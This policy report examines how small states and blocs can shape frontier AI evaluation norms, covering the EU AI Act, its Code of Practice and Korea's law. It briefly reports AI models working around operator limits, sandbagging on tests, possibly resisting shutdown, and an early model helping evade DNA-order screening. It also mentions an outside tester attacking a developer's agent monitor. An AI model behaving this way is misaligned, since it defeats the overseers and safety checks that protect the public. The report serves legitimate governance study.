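# How small states and regional blocs can shape global AI evaluation norms

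## Who writes the tests for frontier AI, and what counts as adopting them

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models that are among the most capable yet built. Before releasing a model, they test how useful and how dangerous it is. For instance, they check whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it works around the limits its operators set. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do.

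The most capable models come mostly from the United States and China, but people everywhere bear the risks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes the awkward position of other governments, which have to govern models built by foreign companies they can neither license nor tax. General-purpose AI (GPAI) is the EU's legal term for models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and frontier models are the most capable of these. Such a government can try to influence the evaluation norm, the shared expectation about who tests models, which tests they run, how and when they run them, and what anyone does with the results.

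Safety is one reason for countries to want a say in how AI is tested. Another is that tests reflect the assumptions of the people who write them. Deshmukh (2026), in *The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks*, argues that American evaluation practice has become the default abroad, and that countries that import it also get its blind spots. Studies in India, for example, have found that widely used models contain stereotypes about caste and religion that Western fairness tests detect poorly. Deshmukh proposes "evaluation sovereignty", meaning domestic institutions that can design and check tests against local languages, laws and risks.

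### What an evaluation looks like

A capability test measures what a model can do, often with its safeguards switched off so that refusals don't hide its ability. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, SecureBio, an independent tester of biological risks, gave the model a set of hard questions on laboratory virology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. Other capability tests are practical. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had OpenAI's models try to break into a simulated company network in which nobody had planted a way in.

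A safeguard test measures whether a model's protections work. SecureBio also asked GPT-6.2 Astra for help in evading the checks that screen orders for synthetic DNA. The model is trained to refuse such requests, and separate filters block dangerous biology requests. With the filters off, an early version refused only 2.1% of the requests, while previous pre-release models had refused all of them. Every version refused all the requests when the full production safeguards were on.

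Human uplift studies randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare how the two groups do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 who had AI models as well as the internet, 4 finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). So few participants finished that the trial could not detect a modest effect. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks put the likely benefit at about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

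Those models date from mid-2025 and are well behind today's, so the result is a poor guide to current risk. The gap between kinds of test is the more durable finding. Hong and colleagues note that models of that generation were already beating experts on written biology tests, but they did little to help beginners do lab work. A regulator relying on the written tests would have been more worried than one relying on the trial.

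### Six decisions inside a norm, and who makes them now

An evaluation norm combines decisions about which test to use, how to run it, what score counts as a pass, who does the testing, when they do it, and what happens as a result. A government may shape only one of these decisions, so it helps to consider them separately.

By default the developers make nearly all of these decisions, and they set them out in two kinds of document. A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it looks for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card is a technical report, released with a model, on how the company built, tested and deployed it. Outsiders who want to check a company's testing often have little else to go on. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, assessed how open and checkable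 the system card was but did not test the models.

Developers agree less on which tests to use than the long tables of scores in these reports suggest. Deshmukh cites a finding that 63.2% of the benchmarks (standardised tests with a fixed scoring method) that developers highlight are each used by only one developer. Companies can pick the benchmarks on which their models score well.

Evaluation methods are not settled either. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), leading organisations define "uplift" differently. The American research institute RAND uses it to mean any gain in human performance from access to AI. AISI uses it to mean the help a bad actor might get with a harmful task. OpenAI rarely uses the word, but has used it to mean the improvement of one model version over another, which involves no human participants. Two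 governments could therefore both require an "uplift study" and receive results that nobody can compare.

Companies have the most discretion in setting the pass mark. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with tighter and looser safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them concludes, with some uncertainty, that the model reached CB-1 but not CB-2. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) organises its tests around the company's own levels, "High" and "Critical". Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated ones for novel weapons and for the automation of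 AI research. A threshold also need not be a number. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the next version, Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2, but complained that readers cannot tell what score would have changed the verdict.

Developers usually run the tests themselves. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house and engaged outsiders for some. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes sections on tests by AISI and by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, but many more on OpenAI's own tests. In their frameworks, developers commit to outside testing only in qualified terms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collects these commitments. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each provide for external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI will work with third parties "when available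 and feasible".

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, assessed how far Claude Mythos 5.2 could do AI research. It worked under an unpaid agreement, through an external interface to the model and with some information that Anthropic supplied. METR drafted the summary of its findings, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. Anthropic therefore had some influence over the terms of access and the wording of the summary. METR disclosed these arrangements, and they do not make the findings wrong.

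*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders rarely get a model more than a few weeks before launch, though the American and British government institutes have had deeper access than most. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and delivered first findings four days later and a final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17. Hong and colleagues' study needed eight weeks in the laboratory, so the schedule alone rules out their method, which comes closest to measuring real-world harm.

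Anthropic states that outside testers' findings contribute to its risk assessment and its decision on whether to launch, but the company still makes that decision.

Outside evaluators have begun to get deeper access to frontier developers' systems. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. This was the first time an outsider had assessed a frontier developer's internal systems from within. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host more such work, as Charnock and colleagues report, but these promises are also voluntary.

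### Small states, middle powers and blocs

In AI testing, a small state is a country whose market is too small for a global company to redesign a product for it alone. A middle power hosts no frontier developer but has influence through its market, region or regulation. A regional bloc is a group of neighbouring states that makes rules or guidance together, such as the European Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The labels overlap. Singapore, for example, has a small market, belongs to ASEAN, and is one of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues identify as middle powers.

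Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is, but they tend to look at military and material strength, regional influence and conduct in multilateral institutions. Writers on AI narrowed the term to the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues dropped the wealth test because it would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample. They define an AI middle power as a country that can't regulate at the point where a developer creates a model, but still has some influence over how companies deploy models or what they must demonstrate.

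Three countries are borderline cases under that definition. France has Mistral AI and Canada has Cohere, and both companies train and release general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues still count the two countries as middle powers, because outside estimates put both companies' training runs below 10^26 computing operations, the threshold for a "frontier" model under a Californian law. Computing power is only a proxy for capability, so this judgement could date quickly. On a literal reading, Britain would be a host because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the company's parent is American, and Britain too is among the twenty.

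### Five steps of adoption

Whether a norm has taken hold depends on what developers do about it, and they can do more or less. Adoption has five steps, in rough order of what they cost the company:

1. The developer signs a text, such as a code of practice or a joint declaration.
2. It reports its results in the form that the text asks for.
3. It runs tests that it would not otherwise have run.
4. It gives outsiders access to a model before release.
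5. It changes or delays a release because of a result.

The later steps are easier to recognise than one might expect. SecureBio told OpenAI that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra seldom refused requests. Before launch, OpenAI responded with an updated version that refused every request in the same test, with the filters still off. OpenAI made this change because of a test result, though the change was limited because the production filters had blocked those requests all along. Outsiders would find it much harder to establish that a company ran extra tests, because they would have to know what it would have done anyway.

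A developer can skip steps or reverse them. For example, it can open a model to outside testers without having signed anything. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes the first time Anthropic left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations. AISI's tests appear again two months later in the system card for Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz reviewed. Pre-release access can therefore change from one model to the next and is worth checking for each.

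Signing alone is weak evidence of influence. A company gives up little by signing a text that describes its existing practice, and because companies choose what they sign, those that sign a demanding text are likely to be the ones that already came closest to meeting it. A company can also sign and still make most of the six decisions itself. A developer that promises to test for dangerous biological capabilities may still choose the questions, run the tests, set the threshold and revise it the following year.

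Even a real change in behaviour can be hard to credit to one government. According to its system card, Anthropic has a single compliance framework for both California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and it engages outside evaluators under that framework. The EU code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. Illinois, as Charnock and colleagues point out, now requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. The next American company to bring in an outside tester could therefore be responding to either the EU code or the Illinois law.

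## How rules spread from governments to foreign companies

Companies often follow a government's rules in places where those rules have no legal force. Scholars call it de facto diffusion when companies do this worldwide, and de jure diffusion when other governments copy a rule into their own law. Most theories of how rules spread come from studies of areas such as car exhaust, chemicals and banking, so they only partly fit AI testing. They also differ on how much the size of a government's market matters, which is the central question for a small state.

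### The pull of a large market

In the 1990s critics of globalisation feared a "race to the bottom", in which governments weaken their standards to attract business. Scholars called this the Delaware effect, after the American state that won the competition to register companies by offering the rules managers liked best. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described the reverse and named it the California effect.

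*Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) explains that a firm must meet a large, strict market's standards to sell there. Once it has paid to adapt, it gains if its home government adopts the same standards, because it can sell the same product in both markets and its unprepared rivals face new costs. Such a firm may lobby alongside environmentalists, in what the literature calls a "Baptists and bootleggers" alliance, after two groups that both gained from bans on alcohol.

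The effect is most likely under four conditions: the rule concerns a product rather than how a firm makes it, the strict market is large relative to the exporter's own, adapting costs little relative to the value of access, and the exporter's main foreign market is the stricter one. The first condition limits the theory considerably. Steel from a dirty furnace looks the same as steel from a clean one, so a country that buys steel has little influence over how it is made.

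AI rules can be product standards or process standards. A test of whether a finished model helps people make biological weapons is a product standard. A rule on how a developer monitors the AI agents it uses internally is a process standard, and according to the theory, foreign governments have little leverage over it.

The evidence for the California effect is mixed. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* (Perkins and Neumayer, 2012) found evidence consistent with it among developing countries that export cars to places with stricter emission standards. *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) examined what American states spent on reducing pollution between 1977 and 1994 and found at best a minor role for California. Cost seems to explain some of the variation. Princen, whose research Vogel and Kagan review, compared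 two European bans. The ban on fur from animals caught in leg traps led to stricter policies in Canada and, to a lesser extent, the United States, where adapting was cheap. The ban on hormone-treated beef, which would have cost American producers far more to meet, did not change American rules.

A small state has little to gain from this mechanism on its own, but it may do better inside a bloc. Golub, another scholar in the same review, found that Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark set environmental product standards that kept out goods from laxer EU members. The EU often responded by harmonising its rules close to the stricter level. Denmark could not have changed the European car industry alone, but it belonged to the EU, which could bind its neighbours.

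Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, gave the EU's own version of the California effect its name in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). Her shorter article, *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), sets out five conditions:

1. Market size. Access has to be worth more to foreign firms than the cost of adapting. An EU rule on recyclable car parts had little effect on American carmakers, who sold almost no cars there, but Japanese and Korean makers adapted.
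2. Regulatory capacity. The government needs expert staff and the power to punish firms or shut them out.
3. Strict standards. A firm that meets the strictest rule can usually sell under the laxer ones too.
4. Inelastic targets. The rule has to bear on something that cannot easily move away. Consumers seldom emigrate to escape a product rule, whereas capital moves readily.
5. Non-divisibility. Firms have to find it impossible or uneconomic to keep different standards in different markets.

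The EU can regulate foreign firms that sell to Europeans because it has a large market, the capacity to regulate, strict rules, and consumers who can't easily move elsewhere. Those firms have a reason to apply an EU rule in their other markets only if the rule is non-divisible, meaning that it would be expensive to comply in Europe alone.

Bradford identifies three reasons why a firm might be unable to follow different rules in different markets. The first is economic. Dow Chemical, for example, decided to make all its products comply with the EU's chemicals regulation, wherever it sold them. The second is legal. In 2001 the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell. The American authorities had cleared the deal, but two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. The third is technical. Google, for example, found it hard to isolate the data it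 collected in Europe. By contrast, film distributors could divide the DVD market with region codes, and a company can easily pay different minimum wages in different countries.

People also use "Brussels effect" loosely for other ways that EU rules spread. Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* separates the voluntary corporate adoption that Bradford describes from laws that apply directly to companies abroad, laws that other countries copy, and EU policies that enter international agreements and standards. The distinction matters because a company that obeys an EU law with extraterritorial reach is complying with a legal duty, so its compliance is not evidence of whether it would have extended the rule voluntarily.

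### A worked example

A simple calculation shows when a developer would adopt a foreign testing rule. All the numbers are invented. Suppose a government requires an evaluation before a developer may sell a model in its market. The developer expects to earn a profit V there, before the costs of the rule. It faces these costs:

- F = $4 million to run the evaluation once.
- d = $0.5 million for the documentation that each market requires.
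- s = $3 million to keep a separate version of the model for that market.
- g = the profit it gives up elsewhere if it sells the compliant version everywhere. This is zero if the rule requires only a test, and positive if the rule also requires changes that customers dislike.

Selling one compliant version worldwide costs F + d + g, while keeping a separate version costs F + d + s. The developer therefore applies the rule worldwide when g is smaller than s. It withdraws from the market unless V is larger than F + d plus the smaller of g and s.

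| Invented case (in $ millions) | V | g | Cheapest way to comply | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bloc, mild change to the model | 200 | 1 | 4 + 0.5 + 1 = 5.5 | Sells one compliant version worldwide |
| Large bloc, unpopular change to the model | 200 | 20 | 4 + 0.5 + 3 = 7.5 | Keeps a separate version for the bloc |
| Small state, its own test and a mild change | 3 | 1 | 4 + 0.5 + 1 = 5.5 | Withdraws |
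| Small state that accepts the large bloc's test and worldwide version | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | Stays |

If a small state accepts a large bloc's test, an AI model can stay on sale there with some extra paperwork, but the bloc has decided what the test contains.

Small states could instead agree on a test among themselves. Suppose ten states have rules that require only a test, and each market is worth $3 million to the developer. If each state insists on its own test, the developer must pay $4 million for testing (F) and $500,000 for documentation in each one. That is more than any of the markets is worth, so it leaves all ten. If the ten states accept a single test, the developer pays F once and $5 million for documentation. The total of $9 million is less than the $30 million the ten markets are worth together, so it stays in all of them.

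The coalition does not need to be that large. A common test pays for itself once the number of states exceeds F / (V − d), which is 1.6 with these numbers, so two states are enough. If each market were worth only $1 million, the coalition would need nine states.

Work that Vogel and Kagan discuss suggests that the minimum size of a coalition matters. Genschel and Plümper compared international rules on bank capital, which succeeded, with a European attempt at a common tax on interest payments, which failed. A few countries could gain from stricter bank rules on their own, and the gains grew as others joined, but the tax needed many countries from the start. A shared AI test looks more like the bank rules, if the first few members have markets worth serving. Countries could share a test through mutual recognition, in which each country accepts a test that the others accept. ASEAN already has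 such agreements for other goods.

The example leaves out time, which may matter more than money to a company that earns billions. Outside testers usually get only a few weeks before a launch, and ten evaluators with ten different methods would struggle to fit into that period. The table also omits the developer's option to keep selling and ignore the rule. A state that cannot detect a breach or collect a fine has little power to stop this, however much its market is worth.

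### Testing under Bradford's five conditions

The EU, with about 450 million consumers, meets the condition on market size. Singapore and Norway are too small to meet it and can do so only by acting with other states.

Governments have more choice over capacity, which Bradford treats as something they decide to build. A rich small state can hire people who know how to test models, and large jurisdictions may neglect to. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) reports that when the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the Commission estimated that each member state would need between 1 and 25 extra staff to enforce it. The paper also describes how the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, made a small country, Ireland, responsible for policing many of the largest American technology companies because their European headquarters are there. Ireland's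 regulator could not keep up, and in 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties reported that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved.

A government can be strict about any of the six decisions inside an evaluation norm. Bradford points out that different governments may be strict on different dimensions. A firm that cannot separate its markets then has to meet the strictest version of every part, and this combined standard is tougher than any one government's. A state can therefore add a test that nobody else requires, for instance on a local language. But the state still needs a large enough market, or a cheap enough test, to make complying worthwhile for the developer.

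A developer can avoid a government's rules on research or training by moving that work abroad, but moving doesn't exempt it from rules on selling a model to the country's residents. For this reason, Siegmann and Anderljung warned that rules on research and development could drive talent out of the EU. The warning matters less to most small states, which have no frontier developer to lose. Their problem is that a company can launch elsewhere first and decide later whether their market is worth entering.

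Testing differs most from paperwork in its non-divisibility. When a developer tests a model for a dangerous capability, such as planning a cyberattack, the result holds for that model in every country. The company has already paid for the test and knows the result when it launches in Brazil. Documentation is easy to divide, because the company can send a detailed safety report to one regulator and nothing to the others.

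A developer may find it easy or hard to limit its response to a bad evaluation result to one market. Siegmann and Anderljung say this depends on where the product "forks" into two versions. Forking early, such as by retraining a model on different data, means paying twice for the most expensive part of the work, while forking late is cheap. When Europe revised its rules on driver assistance, Tesla used a software update to cut back Autopilot there and left cars elsewhere unchanged.

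Safeguards on a frontier model differ in how easily a developer can vary them by country. A developer can switch a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions on or off for each country, but it has less reason to maintain two models, one trained to refuse those questions and one not. A government that wants its norm to have effects abroad would therefore do better to push for changes to the model than for filters around it. Launch dates are also easy to vary by country, so a rule that leads a company to run a test everywhere may still delay the release in only one place.

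A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can no longer keep a stricter version for one market, because anyone can copy the file across borders. Releasing the weights then looks more like the GE–Honeywell merger, since the company either releases the model to the world or does not.

### Routes that depend less on market size

Governments also copy one another for reasons that have little to do with exporters. *Introduction: The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006) studies the spread of free markets and democracy in the late twentieth century. It defines diffusion as a process in which one government's choices depend systematically on the earlier choices of others. Governments can also arrive at the same policy independently, and this is a real possibility in AI. Two countries that require the same cyber test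 may both be responding to the same attack.

They identify four mechanisms of diffusion. Each has different implications for a small state:

- Coercion: a powerful country changes the costs and benefits that a weaker one faces, through threats, aid, trade terms or control of expertise. A small state is usually on the receiving end.
- Competition: governments change their policies to win investment or market share. A small state that hopes to attract data centres may be tempted to ask developers for less testing.
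- Learning: governments watch what happened elsewhere and update their views. A small state can contribute here if it runs a test well and publishes enough for others to judge the results.
- Emulation: governments imitate leaders or successful peers, sometimes with little thought about whether the policy works. A small state with a reputation for competence may find imitators, though perhaps not for good reasons.

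Learning and emulation are the promising mechanisms for small states, but both describe how governments influence each other. A developer might not notice a test until several governments have adopted it and their combined market exceeds the threshold in the worked example.

Rules also spread through technical standards, many of which are written by private bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and used by companies and regulators around the world. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli found that countries did well in these bodies when their domestic system for setting standards fitted the international one. Economic power and technical merit alone did not explain who got their way. In product standards this favoured Europeans, whose national bodies inform firms early and present a single position. Under the American system, with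 its many competing organisations, firms often learned of a proposal when it was already hard to change.

Their theory is encouraging for small states, because a country can organise itself well without being large. But it still has to pay experts on the behaviour of frontier models to attend meetings for years, and most people with that expertise work for the developers.

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how norms spread through persuasion in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). In their "norm life cycle", committed advocates, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, first persuade a few governments. Once enough governments have adopted the norm, others follow in a cascade, largely to protect their reputations. Finally, people stop debating the norm and follow it out of habit. Finnemore and Sikkink thought the cascade rarely begins before a third of the world's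 states have adopted the norm.

A norm also needs the states that are critical to its purpose, however many others adopt it. A treaty against landmines needs countries that make or use landmines. By the same reasoning, a norm on testing frontier AI needs the United States and China. Small states can start the cycle and make up much of the first third of states to adopt the norm, but if only they accept it, it would not cover the most capable models.

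In *Norm Entrepreneurs* (2002), Christine Ingebritsen argued that the Scandinavian countries had influenced world politics on the environment, conflict resolution and aid despite having little military or economic weight. Part of their authority came from doing at home what they recommended abroad. Sweden could reduce its own pollution before urging other countries to do the same, but most small states have no frontier AI developer, so they cannot set an example by testing their own frontier models. They can still set an example by testing a foreign company's models, if the company gives them access.

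### Forecasts and doubts about the EU's reach

The EU's AI Act became the main test case for these theories before it was law. In August 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that parts of it would spread both de facto and de jure. They expected the strongest effects among "high-risk" systems, such as medical devices and software for managing workers, and weaker effects where markets were already regional, as in credit scoring and many government uses. The Commission thought high-risk systems would make up 5–15% of the EU's AI market.

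Engler was more cautious in the Brookings Institution's *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, published the same year. He forecast a strong effect on international platforms such as LinkedIn, whose algorithms learn from one worldwide network of users, but a much weaker one on software built on local data, such as a system that screens job applications for one employer. The developer of such a system could follow the Act for its European customers and skip the expensive parts elsewhere.

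The two forecasts also differed on a rule requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Engler's Brookings article predicted that most websites would show the notice to everyone, since adding it costs almost nothing. Siegmann and Anderljung were less sure, because showing it only to Europeans also costs almost nothing. In the worked example's terms, both g and s are close to zero, so the outcome depends on whether customers elsewhere come to expect the notice.

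Both forecasts analysed drafts written before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so neither covered the rules that now matter most for frontier developers. EU legislators later added these duties for general-purpose models, including testing for the most capable ones. Siegmann and Anderljung came closer to anticipating this, noting that large pre-trained models are expensive to train but cheap to supply to further customers, so a rule that forced changes in training could well spread worldwide.

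Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that the Brussels effect is the right model. He prefers Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of "experimentalist governance", which describes governments that share broad goals but are unsure how to reach them. With no central rule-setter, each tries its own approach, watches the others and borrows what works. Crum argues that AI fits this theory because its risks are so uncertain. He also thinks companies can easily tailor AI applications to different markets, because customers can swap one model for another and aren't tied to each other as users of a social network are.

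That argument about divisibility is convincing for applications but less so for frontier models. A carmaker can adapt its voice assistant for each country, but the assistant may run on a model that its developer trained and tested once. Crum's other main argument applies better to frontier models. He points out that the Act mostly sets procedures and leaves the detailed standards for later, with companies and outside experts helping to write them. If the EU is still working out which tests to require, other governments have little finished content to copy and more chance to influence what the EU chooses. This is the most hopeful of the theories for a small state with good evaluators.

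In *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, Almada (2025) is also sceptical, and distinguishes friction from active resistance. One source of friction is a lack of expertise, which would prevent many countries from applying the Act's rules on general-purpose models even if they wanted to. Resistance can come from companies that find the rules too burdensome and from governments that want to develop their own. Friction affects small states most, as they may have to choose between copying a law they cannot enforce and relying on a foreign regulator.

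The EU's AI Act could also do harm if it became the global standard. As Crum recounts, Almada and Radu argued in 2024 that the Act tries to protect fundamental rights with product-safety tools, which suit the task badly. Its adoption elsewhere would have the side effect of spreading weak protection that looks reassuring. Almada adds that the EU has limited powers over fundamental rights, so other jurisdictions may be able to write stricter rules than the EU can.

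Evaluations carry the same risk: the fairness tests used in India missed caste stereotypes. When ten small states accept one shared test, the developer has nine fewer tests to run, but the states lose nine chances to catch what the shared test misses.

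## Binding law: the EU, Korea and other countries without frontier labs

A government can legally require developers to run a particular test, but hardly any government outside the United States and China has done so. In June and July 2026, Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance, national strategies and bills of twenty middle powers, counting the EU as one. Five researchers recorded each provision on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, banning certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded where a jurisdiction had nothing on a subject, and outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

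They found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Evaluation accounts for 136 provisions, spread over sixteen jurisdictions, and only six of the 136 are binding law. Four of those six require somebody to evaluate something:

- Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them.
- Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act on AI also reaches the company that built the model.
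- An EU provision has the European Commission assess some systems built on general-purpose models before they go on sale.
- A Brazilian judicial resolution requires audits of the impact assessments for AI that courts use.

Ninety of the 136 provisions provide for self-assessment and thirty for an independent tester, with some overlap because a document may offer a choice between the two. Most provisions name a kind of test without giving a benchmark or a failing score. Human uplift studies appear only twice.

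The counts are approximate. The researchers made one record per section of a document, so a long guideline can count for more than a short statute. They based their categories partly on the AI Act, which helps the EU look thorough, and they relied on AI-assisted translation for Korean texts. But these problems would have to be very large to change the main result, since 130 of the 136 provisions have no binding force.

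Schwab and colleagues sort the jurisdictions with evaluation rules into four families:

- Binding duties on developers. The EU is the only full member.
- The state as evaluator. In Britain, Japan and Canada the government builds up its own testing capacity, and developers take part by agreement. Japan also writes tests into its purchasing rules, which bind only companies that sell to the government.
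- Published methods. Singapore and India explain how to test a model but do not require anyone to do it.
- Borrowed authority. In Australia and the United Arab Emirates, bodies that already had power over someone have added AI testing to their demands. New South Wales makes its own agencies ask whether an AI system would resist being shut down. The Emirati central bank expects the firms it licenses to have outside experts review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year.

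The families differ most in what happens after a test. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the European AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. The office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

### Korea's binding law and optional certification

Schwab and colleagues' paper seems to contradict itself about Korea. Its summary says that no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but its detailed findings list Korea's Article 30 among the binding provisions that apply to them.

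Both statements can be true if Article 30 is part of a binding law but doesn't require developers to have their models evaluated. According to Anda Bologa, a researcher at the think tank CEPA, developers of "high-impact" systems in Korea file a risk review with the science ministry and can choose to seek outside certification, but the law doesn't require an independent audit. On this reading, the EU is the only one of the twenty jurisdictions that legally requires a developer to test a model.

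Korea's Framework Act and its Enforcement Decree also require "AI business operators", a category that includes developers, to assess and manage risks, and they set a computing threshold for the largest models. No other middle power outside the EU has legislated duties for these companies on its own initiative. But the Act refers to broader concerns such as critical infrastructure, public health and financial stability, and doesn't name catastrophic risks such as biological weapons or loss of human control over a model. A company could plausibly meet a duty to assess the broader concerns without running any of the dangerous-capability tests that appear in system cards.

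The penalties are small too. Bologa puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, about €21,000. The hypothetical developer in the earlier example paid $4 million for an evaluation, so it would save money by skipping the evaluation and paying the fine. Real companies have other reasons to comply, since Korean officials can also order them to fix a system.

### What the EU requires

The AI Act places some duties on providers of every general-purpose model and heavier ones on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. Regulators can judge a model's capability with benchmarks and other technical tools. So that they don't have to do this for every model, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

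Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model against attack and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The article does not specify which tests to run or what counts as a bad result.

Those details are in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted over nine months and the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and a company can show that it complies with the Act by other means.

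The Code has limited legal weight even for companies that sign it. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Schwab and colleagues explain that a company gets a legal presumption of compliance only by following a formal European standard, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. In 2026 the EU also amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus package, removing the Commission's power to extend a code to companies that had not signed it.

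The Code deals with each of the six decisions in an evaluation norm to a different extent:

| Decision | What the Code asks of signatories | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Which test | Cover four named risks and include open-ended testing | The particular benchmarks, tasks or studies |
| How to run it | Meet scientific standards and draw out the model's full ability | The techniques |
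| Pass mark | Define measurable risk levels and leave a safety margin | Where the levels lie and how wide the margin is |
| Who tests | Use outside evaluators as well as in-house staff, with exceptions | Which evaluators to appoint |
| When | Complete a full assessment before sale and lighter checks earlier | The points that trigger the lighter checks |
| What follows | Do not proceed if the risk is unacceptable | Whether the risk is acceptable |

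The four named risks are attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Companies must also look for other systemic risks.

Appendix 3 of the chapter sets three scientific standards for evaluations. Internal validity means that a result reflects the ability under test rather than a flaw in the test, such as answers that leaked into the training data. External validity means that the result holds outside the test. Written biology exams can lack external validity, as the laboratory trial with novices suggested. Reproducibility means that another team could repeat the evaluation and get the same result.

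The appendix also covers "elicitation", the work of getting a model to show what it can do. A model may score badly because the testers gave it poor tools or too little computing time. It may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code therefore calls for testers to match the skill and resources of the people likely to misuse the model, and to give the model the tools it would have in ordinary use. A company that tests a model only as a chatbot without tools and then sells it as an agent with internet access would not meet this standard.

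Testers should have enough time, computing power and access, including to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, a human uplift study of the kind the Code lists as a possible method, took twice as long.

A company can do without outside evaluators if the new model is no riskier than an earlier model that has already passed the process. It can also do without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. This second exception could matter a good deal while so few organisations can test frontier models. After release, signatories must also give some independent researchers free access to the model, and they cannot normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

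The Code gives outsiders the least say over the pass mark. It requires developers to define at least one risk level that their model has not yet reached, and Anthropic's two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons take this form. Anthropic could choose different thresholds and still comply with this part of the Code, as long as it could justify them to the AI Office.

The company puts that justification in a Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office before the model goes on sale. In the report, the company has to explain why the risks are acceptable, what could make that judgement wrong, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The AI Office therefore sees reasoning that other governments and the public usually don't.

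### Who signed

By August 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI of France and Cohere of Canada. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

Most of the leading American developers have signed the Code, but none of the leading Chinese ones have. Meta publicly declined to sign in July 2025 and was still missing from the list a year later, as were the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. Article 55 still applies to any of these companies that sells a model with systemic risk in the EU, but the AI Office has to judge their testing without an agreed set of commitments to check it against.

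### Where the computing thresholds fall

Korea's computing threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The same model can therefore fall on different sides of the two laws.

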